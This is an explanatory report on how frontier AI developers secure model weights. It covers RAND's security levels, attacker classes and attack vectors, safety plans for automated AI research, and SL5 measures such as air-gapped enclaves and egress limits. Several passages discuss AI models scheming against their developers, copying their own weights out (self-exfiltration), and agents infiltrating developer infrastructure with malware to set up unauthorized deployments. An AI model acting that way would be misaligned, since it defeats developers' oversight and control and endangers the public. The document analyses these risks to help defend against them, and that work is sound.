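# How Well Frontier AI Developers Protect Their Model Weights, Compared with Recommended Security Levels

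## Model weights and the five RAND security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A frontier model is one that matches or beats the most capable models of its day, and the file containing its weights can take up terabytes. Anyone with a copy of that file can run and modify the model without the developer. Exfiltration is the security term for copying the file out of the developer's systems without authorization. AI companies have always had a commercial reason to prevent it. Governments and safety researchers now have reasons to care too, because future models may pose risks to national security. They need a common way to describe how much protection is enough.

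RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a developer's defenses can probably stop. Several safety plans have adopted this scale.

### What a copy gives away

The main expense in producing a model is training, for which RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. In 2024, RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

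Most of a developer's safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy of a model. A company that serves a model over the internet can screen requests, keep logs, and close the account of a customer who asks for help with a weapon. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, outside these controls. Training also gives a model some tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which a stolen copy keeps, but whoever holds the copy can weaken that tendency with further training. The developer can't recall the copy and may never learn of the theft. As SecurityWeek pointed out in an article on RAND's framework, an advanced intruder can break in and copy the weights without altering the original file.

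Model weights are only valuable in use, and RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect them. During training, the weights sit on the machines of a large computing cluster. Researchers then work on the trained model, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for some purpose. Employees use the model inside the company. Customers use it through an API, an online interface that takes in requests and returns answers. Sometimes a separate organization runs the model on its own premises, and then the weights are only as safe as that organization's systems. The API is difficult to secure because customers expect it to be available all the time, so the developer cannot simply disconnect the machines that serve them.

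The defender has some advantages. A file of several terabytes is slow to move and comparatively easy to spot in transit. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, since customers want answers and researchers want to run experiments. The developer can therefore have nearly everyone work with the weights through a narrow interface that makes them hard to copy. This is partly why RAND focused on securing weights. By contrast, an engineer can leave with a model's architecture memorized, and much training data comes from public sources.

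Some people doubt that weights should be locked up at all. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model for anyone to download, and a developer that does this has no reason to guard its own copy. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, in a post that appears in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, recommended a Stanford brief to policymakers who discuss AI weights "like munitions rather than a medium". RAND's report describes what it would take to protect the models that somebody has decided to protect. RAND takes no side on which models those should be.

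### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. The others were government security specialists, security industry figures, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialists in insider threats. In this literature, an insider is someone with legitimate access who steals secrets or is used by others to steal them.

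The team used the interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a distinct method that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. The team included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It also included some vectors without public proof, when most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or when several experts testified to real cases that remain secret.

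Four of the categories cover ordinary cybersecurity attacks: running unauthorized code, compromising existing credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the primary security system, for example through a second, less protected copy of the weights. AI-specific attack vectors include weaknesses in machine-learning software and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. Supply chain attacks go through the vendors, equipment and outside code that a company relies on. Nontrivial access to data or networks includes wiretaps and reading signals that equipment leaks. Unauthorized physical access to systems ranges from planting a device to a military takeover. The last category is human intelligence, an espionage term for working through people, such as by bribing an employee or getting an agent hired.

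Strong security in one category does not make up for weak security in another. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen by an engineer who needs money.

### Five sizes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The figures in the table are approximate upper limits for a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting algorithmic insights rather than weights, reprints the definitions unchanged.

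| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; hacker groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
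| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations of leading state cyber institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The budgets in the top two rows understate what a state attacker can do. A state also has legal cover, can intercept communications, and can reuse tools and access it has already paid for, so another operation costs it much less than building the capability did.

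OC3 includes both insiders and cybercrime syndicates. A senior researcher with a grudge has far less money than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The OC categories classify operations, not states, and one state can mount operations in more than one category. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. Whether SL4 would hold against a particular government therefore depends on how much that government wants the model, which a developer has no good way of knowing.

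### One vector, three attackers

A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has yet found or dealt with, so there is no update to fix it. Finding and exploiting an individual zero-day is one of the 38 vectors. The feasibility table in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives it a score of 2 for OC2 attackers, such as a lone professional with a few weeks to spend, which means a single operation has a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. The score is 4 (60 to 80 percent) for OC3 attackers, such as a crime syndicate, and 5 (more than 80 percent) for OC5 attackers, such as a top-priority state operation.

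An exploit counts as successful here if it helps the attacker toward the weights, though several further steps may be needed to steal them. The percentages are for a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 defenses and do not apply to a company that has hardened its systems.

These percentages also refer to a single attempt. If five attackers each had a 30 percent chance of success, the middle of the OC2 band, and tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. This overstates the effect, because real attempts on the same company face the same defenses and so are not independent. Still, the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attackers, and RAND warns that many weak attackers can add up.

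RAND lists direct access to zero-days at scale as a separate vector from finding a single zero-day, and scores it 1 for OC2, 2 for OC3 and 5 for OC5. The experts' opinions differed widely on this vector, as they did on most methods that only a few attackers use.

RAND used these scores to place each countermeasure in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the relevant attack vector. Protection against individual zero-days therefore begins at SL2. At SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that the attacker may already have one. The team then revised this first draft of the levels in several rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping layers of defense in case one fails.

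### The five levels

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, which is a set of concrete measures that it estimates to be the minimum for that level. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table gives a small selection.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access controls and access logs for sensitive assets; multifactor authentication |
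| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; encryption with managed keys; mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through interfaces that hinder copying; approval by more than one person for sensitive actions; an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state cyber institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four independent security layers |
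| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent security layers |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good security practices applied everywhere, without blind spots. RAND calls insider threats one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, but the SL2 benchmark is not designed to stop them. SL3 is the first level that is, and it mainly involves reducing the number of people and programs that can access the weights.

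At SL4, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and builds the protection into dedicated hardware, which may mean changing how data centers are set up. In confidential computing, for example, the processor keeps data protected even while working on them. Developers can also set an egress limit, which caps the rate at which data can leave a network so that a file as large as the weights would take a long time to steal. RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought legitimate users would barely notice them, while others thought them useless against theft and ruinous for legitimate work.

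SL5 is meant to protect model weights against the most capable attackers. RAND (2024) judged that this was not yet feasible for an internet-connected model, and that developing and installing the missing measures might take about five years. It expected developers to need help from the national security community. A separate, more detailed SL5 standard came later.

### What a level does not promise

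RAND qualifies its definitions of the security levels. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers. The SL4 definition refers to most standard operations, and the SL5 definition is weaker still, describing a system that one could plausibly claim stops most top-priority operations. RAND attaches no percentage to any of these. Because of the qualifiers, a developer could meet the definition of SL4 and still lose its weights to an OC4 attacker.

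The benchmarks are rougher than the definitions. RAND expected them to need correction over time and described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, co-wrote the report. Irregular's short summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, uses the words "preliminary" and "roughly achieve".

A list of controls therefore cannot prove that a company has reached a security level. A company could have every measure in the SL3 benchmark and also a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, which an attacker could steal without facing the other controls. The benchmarks are more useful for showing that a company has not reached a level. If a company consistently falls short of the SL3 measures and has nothing equivalent in their place, there is good reason to think it is not at SL3. This difference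 is important when interpreting public evidence about AI companies, which consists largely of lists of controls.

The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and had only minor disagreements about the details of SL3. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were much deeper. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical. A claim that a company has reached SL4 is therefore much more open to dispute than a claim that it has reached SL2, even if everyone has the same facts.

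The scale may be too optimistic. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so any list of known methods will be incomplete. The analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company has a significantly harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers against it.

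### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival collects the model's answers to a large number of requests and trains its own model on them. The resulting model has different weights and some of the original's skills, and the rival has to pay for the training run. Distillation can work through the same API that customers use, so securing the stored weights more tightly does not prevent it. The relevant measures in RAND's benchmarks include capping the number of requests from one set of credentials and screening suspicious queries.

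RAND included distillation among its 38 attack vectors, alongside model extraction, in which the attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's responses. RAND rated both as hard. Distillation scored 1 for OC2, 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5, and model extraction scored no higher in any category. But RAND also warned that the nature of both attacks could change very rapidly, and the experts agreed on little except that the uncertainty was large. The ratings date from mid-2024 and deserve little weight now. A distilled copy of a model is not evidence that anyone broke into the systems where the developer keeps the weights.

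### Losing the methods

A developer can also lose its algorithmic insights, the methods behind a model, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a technique that makes the finished model cheaper to run. RAND's 2024 report left these out. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same approach to them, drawing on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts.

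Such methods are valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. A thief who steals weights immediately has a working model, while one who steals a training method must still train a model but can use the method on every model it trains from then on, if it has the computers, data and engineers. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had obtained that technique before its publication could have made each of their later models markedly more useful.

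Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are small and widely spread within a company. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, an SL2 rule that blocks whole categories of attack. It cannot confine insights in the same way, because they appear in code, design documents, chat messages and slides, and the people who use them have to know them. An egress limit that would hold up terabytes of weights for a long time does nothing to stop a few lines of pseudocode, and some of the most important insights are also among the most compact. Workshop participants thought that an insight as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

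The study counts 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, and most of them carry over from the work on weights. Six are specific to insights:

- elicitation, which means drawing information out of people in conversation
- risks from former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen
- data poisoning that sets a model up to leak insights

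The two lists also distribute vectors differently across the categories. The four categories that cover ordinary cybersecurity contain 15 vectors in the list for weights and 10 in the list for insights, while human intelligence goes from five to seven and nontrivial access to data or networks from three to nine. Part of the difference comes from how the two teams divided up their lists, but it fits the experts' statement that people were their biggest worry. The experts also rated several vectors, including exposed credentials and former employees, as feasible even for an OC1 amateur.

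The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to protect against these vectors, each matched to the attacker class of the same number. They build on the levels for weights. The biggest change from one level to the next is in compartmentalization, the practice of splitting up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, developers informally share insights only with the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorized people, and ISL4 uses encryption to separate the compartments from one another. At ISL5, nobody with access to one of the top compartments may work in another, nobody may work remotely on the protected insights, and the benchmark includes on-site living quarters.

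The strictest measures are an unusual way to run a research laboratory, and the experts disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justify the disruption. Hardly any of them denied that the measures are costly or that strong protection needs them. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity questioned the need for them or the expense. A developer may also reasonably choose different levels for its two kinds of secret, weights and insights. The study gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights but stays at level 2 on its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

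## The security that short-timeline safety plans require

Some AI safety researchers expect AI systems to take over most AI research within a few years. Since 2024, several have written plans for what a developer should do in that case, using roughly the safety techniques that already exist. They agree that the theft of a model's weights would be especially damaging once AI can automate AI research, but disagree about whether SL4 would be enough protection by then.

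### Hobbhahn's minimum conditions

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote one of these plans, *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He asked what a company should do at a minimum if it believes it will build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. His median forecast was that an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and that AI companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He thought people who expected slower progress should still plan for this timeline.

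Hobbhahn expected a catastrophe by default unless two conditions were met. The first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers in a way they cannot detect or stop. Model weights and other intellectual property must also be secure, which he defined as "SL4 or higher" when an AI can replace a top researcher.

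Hobbhahn put security on this short list because most other safety work depends on it. A developer can train a model carefully and monitor everything it does, but it can't make someone who steals the weights do the same. He wanted to prevent bad actors from stealing the weights and the model from copying itself out of the company's systems, which he called self-exfiltration. He also wanted to stop people inside the company from running large, unmonitored fine-tuning jobs, which can produce a dangerous model even if the weights never leave the company.

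The future he hoped for also depends on security. In that future, one or a few projects, almost certainly American, would build the first such AI under the protection of the US government and military. The most advanced models would be kept from the public and would work mostly on safety research, doing a century's worth in less than a year. Anyone else who obtained the weights would have no obligation to keep the models from the public or use them for safety research.

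Hobbhahn conceded that a company probably can't implement everything RAND recommends for SL5 within two to three years, so it would have to prioritize. He also warned that some measures take years to develop and won't feel urgent until it is too late to start. One of his cheaper suggestions was for a company to give its security team each new model about three months before release, so that the team could use it to find and fix weaknesses. He said he was not a security expert and asked for better ideas. He did not argue that SL4 would stop a state that made the theft a top priority.

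### What others have asked for

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, had published a list of goals a few months earlier, *The Checklist: What Succeeding at AI Safety Will Involve* (2024). He wrote it as a personal view, not a company commitment. Bowman thought a developer would need to stop "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks" once it had early transformative AI, meaning AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. He used Anthropic's ASL scale rather than RAND's levels, but his description closely resembles SL4. He considered this roughly the most a company could do without heavily interfering with its research and products.

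In a comment on Bowman's checklist, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, replied that this was too little. He called for SL5 or higher once AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive, noting that Bowman himself expected the weights of such a model to be among the most sought-after resources in history. Greenblatt thought even SL5 would soon be inadequate once AI speeds up research more than tenfold in key fields such as weapons and hacking. As a compromise, he proposed reaching SL5 by then and going beyond it within a year, though he admitted this might still be unacceptably risky.

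The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, forecasts security levels rather than recommending them. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its research. Romeo Dean worked out the security assumptions in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (2025). He expected leading American startups to remain at level 2 for weights until 2026, mainly because about 1,000 employees could work with the weights, and to reach level 3 that year. In his forecast, China, which is falling behind, steals the weights of a model called Agent-2 in early 2027, and OpenBrain moves to level 4 only after the theft.

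| Author | Date | Trigger | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman | September 2024 | AI that can replace people in all remote jobs | Stops all but the most sophisticated state attacks (no RAND level named) |
| Greenblatt, replying to Bowman | 2024 | AI that makes AI software researchers more than five times as productive | SL5 or higher |
| Hobbhahn | January 2025 | AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company | SL4 or higher |
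| Dean | April 2025 | Theft of a model that speeds up AI research | SL4 for weights, then SL5 with government help (a forecast) |

The triggers in the table are not interchangeable. In discussions of automated research, a "tenfold speedup" can mean that AI software improves ten times as fast or that researchers get ten times as much work done. The first is a much larger change, because research also needs computing power for experiments. AI that made a company's staff ten times as fast might only triple the overall rate of progress. If computing power is the main bottleneck, a developer could get ten times as much work from its researchers before SL5 becomes its most urgent need.

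The levels in the last column also differ a little in meaning, because Dean attached percentages to his levels and RAND did not. In Dean's version, a company at a given level has a 95 percent chance of defeating the matching attacker's attempt to steal the weights in under two months. An attacker who made six such attempts over a year, each independent of the others, would still have about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of succeeding at least once.

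### The argument, step by step

There are three arguments for strong security at this point. Stealing a model takes away the lead that would give its developer time to be careful, spreads dangerous abilities, and puts the model beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. These arguments do not all support the same security level.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when it builds an AI that can do most AI research. It can spend some of those months testing the model and using it for safety research before building a stronger one. If the rival steals the weights, the company can no longer slow down without falling behind. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are initially only 3 to 9 months behind. A lead also matters more once AI speeds up research, because at triple the normal pace, six months of work produces a year and a half of ordinary progress.

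Whether theft removes the lead depends on the thief's computing power, because automated researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. In the AI 2027 scenario, China can make full use of the stolen model partly because it has built a data center with about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, comparable to what a top American company has. A criminal gang with the same weights would have a very capable model but no prospect of overtaking anyone. This part of the argument therefore applies mostly to theft by a few states and large companies.

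It also assumes that the leader would use its lead for caution, which good security makes possible but doesn't ensure. Hobbhahn's imagined company would accept only a three-month delay, and he assumed that its leaders were trustworthy. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged slower development but disagreed about how to achieve it, Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). But safety work received only about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). That figure understates the effort, since safety research generally needs less computing power than training frontier models does.

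A company can also lose its lead without losing its weights. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post argued that an untrustworthy employee can leak an idea for a better model architecture much more easily than a set of weights, and that open-weight models might catch up if such ideas became the main source of progress. The commenter was about 80 percent confident that AI was developing this way. Hobbhahn's first condition included algorithmic secrets, but SL4 is a standard for protecting weights, so a company could meet it and still leak those secrets through its chat messages.

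The spread of dangerous abilities is a simpler problem. In the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Christopher Painter compared a model's public interface to a front door. If a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, the developer has to make it refuse such requests at the front door and also lock the back door against anyone who might steal the weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worried on a larger scale that capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

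This danger doesn't depend on automated research. A model could be good at designing pathogens long before it could replace a top AI researcher, so the developer might need strong security earlier. The attackers to worry about also differ, because a state that steals a model has reasons to keep it away from terrorists, whereas a criminal group might sell it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommended prioritizing terrorist-proof security, at SL3 or SL4, over superpower-proof security at SL5, which they considered daunting and arguably much less crucial. Their conclusion is reasonable if misuse by small groups is the main concern. It is weaker if a state that steals the model guards its copy badly, because small groups could then steal that copy even if the developer's own is secure.

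The loss of safeguards is the most general part of the argument, since it applies to any thief. The loss isn't total, because a stolen copy keeps its training until someone alters it, and a state would have its own reasons to keep a powerful model under control. Theft therefore makes the developer's safety work much less valuable but not worthless, which is close to how Hobbhahn put it.

The RAND scale is a poor fit for one of Hobbhahn's concerns, that the AI itself could become the attacker. A commenter on his post complained that RAND's threat model leaves this possibility out. A model that writes code on the company's servers already has much of the access that an outside attacker would need months to gain. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a related case in which AI agents infiltrate the developer's infrastructure with malware they wrote and set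 up an unauthorized deployment inside the company. Some SL4 measures, such as egress limits, would hinder a model as well as a human attacker. But a company could reach SL4 against human attackers and still know little about how well it could contain its own model.

### SL4 or SL5

Because SL4 is not designed to stop top-priority operations, it is adequate against a leading cyber nation only as long as the model isn't one of that state's few main targets. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary commercial chatbot, but much less reasonable for a model that can automate AI research, since by the plans' reasoning such a model could determine which country leads in AI.

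If theft would eliminate the leader's advantage, as the first part of the argument holds, a rival state would have every reason to make theft a top priority. That makes it hard to defend SL4 as sufficient. SL4 can still be defended on practical grounds, because a developer may be able to reach it in time and it would stop the far more numerous lesser operations. Hobbhahn's wording, "SL4 or higher", is consistent with this view.

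Some proponents interpret SL5 as an 80 to 90 percent chance that China would fail to steal the weights within two years, even if the theft were among its three highest cyber priorities. Critics with experience in formal security consider that unattainable for a file in daily use, even with everything RAND describes. They also doubt that companies would accept the necessary isolation and supply chain controls, and expect them to install a weaker substitute and call it equivalent. Some of RAND's own experts were just as doubtful that SL5 could work.

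Even if the critics are right about the target, the effort may still be worthwhile because security can delay theft. In AI 2027, OpenBrain protects Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, by closing many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centers. Theft remains possible, but it requires a larger operation by China that OpenBrain is more likely to notice. If the model is out of date within six months, a defense that holds for six months provides most of the protection needed. This argument doesn't apply to dangerous abilities that don't go out of date, such as knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

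People are harder to secure than files. Dean assumed, based roughly on the Manhattan Project, that between 0.5 and 1 percent of employees with privileged access would be leaking to the other side. If the rate were 1 percent and cases were independent, a group of 200 such employees would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one spy or coerced person. Cutting the group to 100 would lower that chance to 63 percent. In Dean's forecast, the last spy happens to lose access when the company makes this cut, which seems optimistic given his own numbers. However, he was writing about algorithmic secrets, and weights are easier to protect from an individual insider.

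### Other objections to strict requirements

A commenter who broadly liked Hobbhahn's plan objected to his claim that leaving out any one of its main elements would very likely lead to catastrophe. The commenter wrote that things could still go well without SL4, "even if just by luck". Hobbhahn agreed that his wording had been too strong. He now preferred to say that going without these measures clearly carries more risk than he, or humanity, should accept, and that the acceptable limit is far below a 100 percent chance of catastrophe.

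His correction leaves developers with more options to consider. If SL4 were strictly necessary, a developer that couldn't reach it in time would have only one acceptable option, which is to stop. If SL4 instead reduces a risk that is too high, the developer has to compare it with other ways to reduce that risk, including slower development or international agreements. Hobbhahn did not make that comparison because he assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing. Another commenter pointed out that the plan largely leaves out work to get the US government involved, even though the government could improve security and restrain the race.

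A more practical objection is the burden SL5 would impose. Greenblatt agreed that it would be large, especially for a company that had to install SL5 in a hurry. An isolated network can't serve customers over the internet, and researchers work more slowly when every use of the weights needs supervision. A company that accepted these limits alone could lose to a less secure competitor and then have less influence over how AI develops. Greenblatt answered that national security would matter more, and commercial sales less, once AI could speed up research this much. That may be true for a government, but a company with investors and billions of dollars in annual costs has a harder time giving up its customers.

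This is partly a problem of incentives. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* pointed out that SL5 requires massive investment, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. It proposed a partnership between companies and government, because the government has the expertise and a reason to pay. If every frontier developer had to meet the same requirement, meeting it would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. But a company cannot easily prove its security to competitors without revealing how that security works, so each would suspect the others of not fully complying.

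Strict security could also concentrate power. Dean forecast that the number of people with privileged access at the leading American company would fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to about 200 in 2027 and then to 100. Hobbhahn suggested it might become reasonable to fire the least trustworthy employees and give the rest more computing power. Such cuts remove possible spies, but also people who might notice and report leaders misusing the model. Government protection brings a related risk because a state that guards the most powerful AI can more easily take control of it.

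A developer can reduce this problem by bringing in outside observers. Ghaffary reported that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. For security purposes, each evaluator is another insider. But evaluators don't need copies of the weights, so a company could strictly limit copying while letting more people see what it is doing. Limits on copying don't protect algorithmic secrets, though, because an evaluator who understands how a model was trained already knows some of them.

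### How close the trigger is

No AI company has reported reaching any of the triggers in the table. The companies' own measurements from 2026 show rapid growth in the use of AI for research, but they do not measure the triggers directly.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task (AL4) means completing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Over 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI does at least large portions under close direction, and none was at AL5.

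*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled its internal records from July to compile about 15,000 tasks and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. There is good reason to want an outside check, because Anthropic relied on its own AI to judge how much work that AI does.

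Even if the ratings are accurate, a 26 percent share does not mean research is close to a tenfold speedup. Suppose the index reflected the time people used to spend on each task, and the tasks Claude leads now took them no time. If everything else took as long as before, people would get through the work about 1.35 times as fast, or 1/(1 − 0.26). For a tenfold gain, they would also have to do the remaining 74 percent more than seven times as fast.

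OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of creating an automated "research intern" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI uses the term for a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That sounds much closer to Hobbhahn's trigger, although a system could be called an automated AI researcher without matching a top human one.

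OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Hobbhahn had forecast that AI would reliably do machine-learning engineering tasks of two to four hours in 2025, if developers worked hard to get the best out of it, and eight-hour tasks in 2026. OpenAI's figures put progress behind that schedule, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI counted the varied tasks its researchers gave to agents rather than a fixed set of engineering problems.

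Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) added that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that their apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. These weaknesses matter a great deal for a trigger based on replacing a top researcher, because top researchers depend heavily on judgment.

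OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40 percent of their team's headcount and 30 percent of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. That is well below Greenblatt's fivefold threshold. The estimate is only an opinion, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them, but these researchers use the agents every day.

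The models themselves were not improving much faster than before, either. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI measured its progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, while Epoch estimated 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI researchers also credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One specialist in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, still felt better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention but was not at all sure this would last.

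These figures offer only limited reassurance to a developer planning its security. The share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and when OpenAI published its November figures, its target date for an automated researcher was only 16 months away. RAND roughly estimates that developing and installing the missing SL5 measures would take five years, so even a company that started in 2024 would not finish until 2029. A company that waits until its own index shows it has reached the trigger will probably start too late.

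## What reaching SL4 and SL5 would take

The most detailed public plan for SL5 is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the requirements that take longest to meet. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026 and came out in May. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though being thanked doesn't imply endorsement.

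The draft prioritizes constructing facilities, procuring hardware, and building an organization that can run both securely. A company has to plan these years ahead, so according to the draft, work must start now if SL5 is to be possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US government's standards institute. Most of the other controls that SL5 needs will come in later versions, so the draft understates the total work.

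Its main use case is a company approaching fully automated AI research. At that stage, the authors expect a model to be worth more for the company's own research than for sale to customers. This partly answers the objection that an isolated network can't serve the public, since a company could keep its best model on that network and sell access to weaker ones from ordinary data centers. But each company decides which of its models need SL5, and one that depends on sales has a reason to decide that few do.

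Reaching SL4 is a smaller project than reaching SL5. Two of SL4's main measures, egress limits and confidential computing, don't require a company to disconnect from the internet, and chips with some form of confidential computing are already on sale. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to work together. That suggests a company could reach SL4 largely on its own.

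### Isolating the network

An SL5 company would develop, train and run its protected models on an air-gapped network (one with no outside connections). The network would contain "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave stays in a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. The air gap mainly defends against state hackers working remotely. The limit also defends against insiders and against a model trying to copy itself out, even if nobody notices the attempt.

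The cap only works if the weights are much larger than the output researchers need. Suppose 10,000 copies of a 10-terabyte model, the size of Agent-3 in AI 2027, each produce 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token. Letting all of that out would require a cap of 2 megabytes per second, and a thief using all of it would need 58 days to remove the weights. With a million copies, the top of Hobbhahn's range for 2028, the cap would have to be 100 times higher, and the theft would take 14 hours. To reduce the output, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or releasing only high-level experiment plans for less capable models to carry out.

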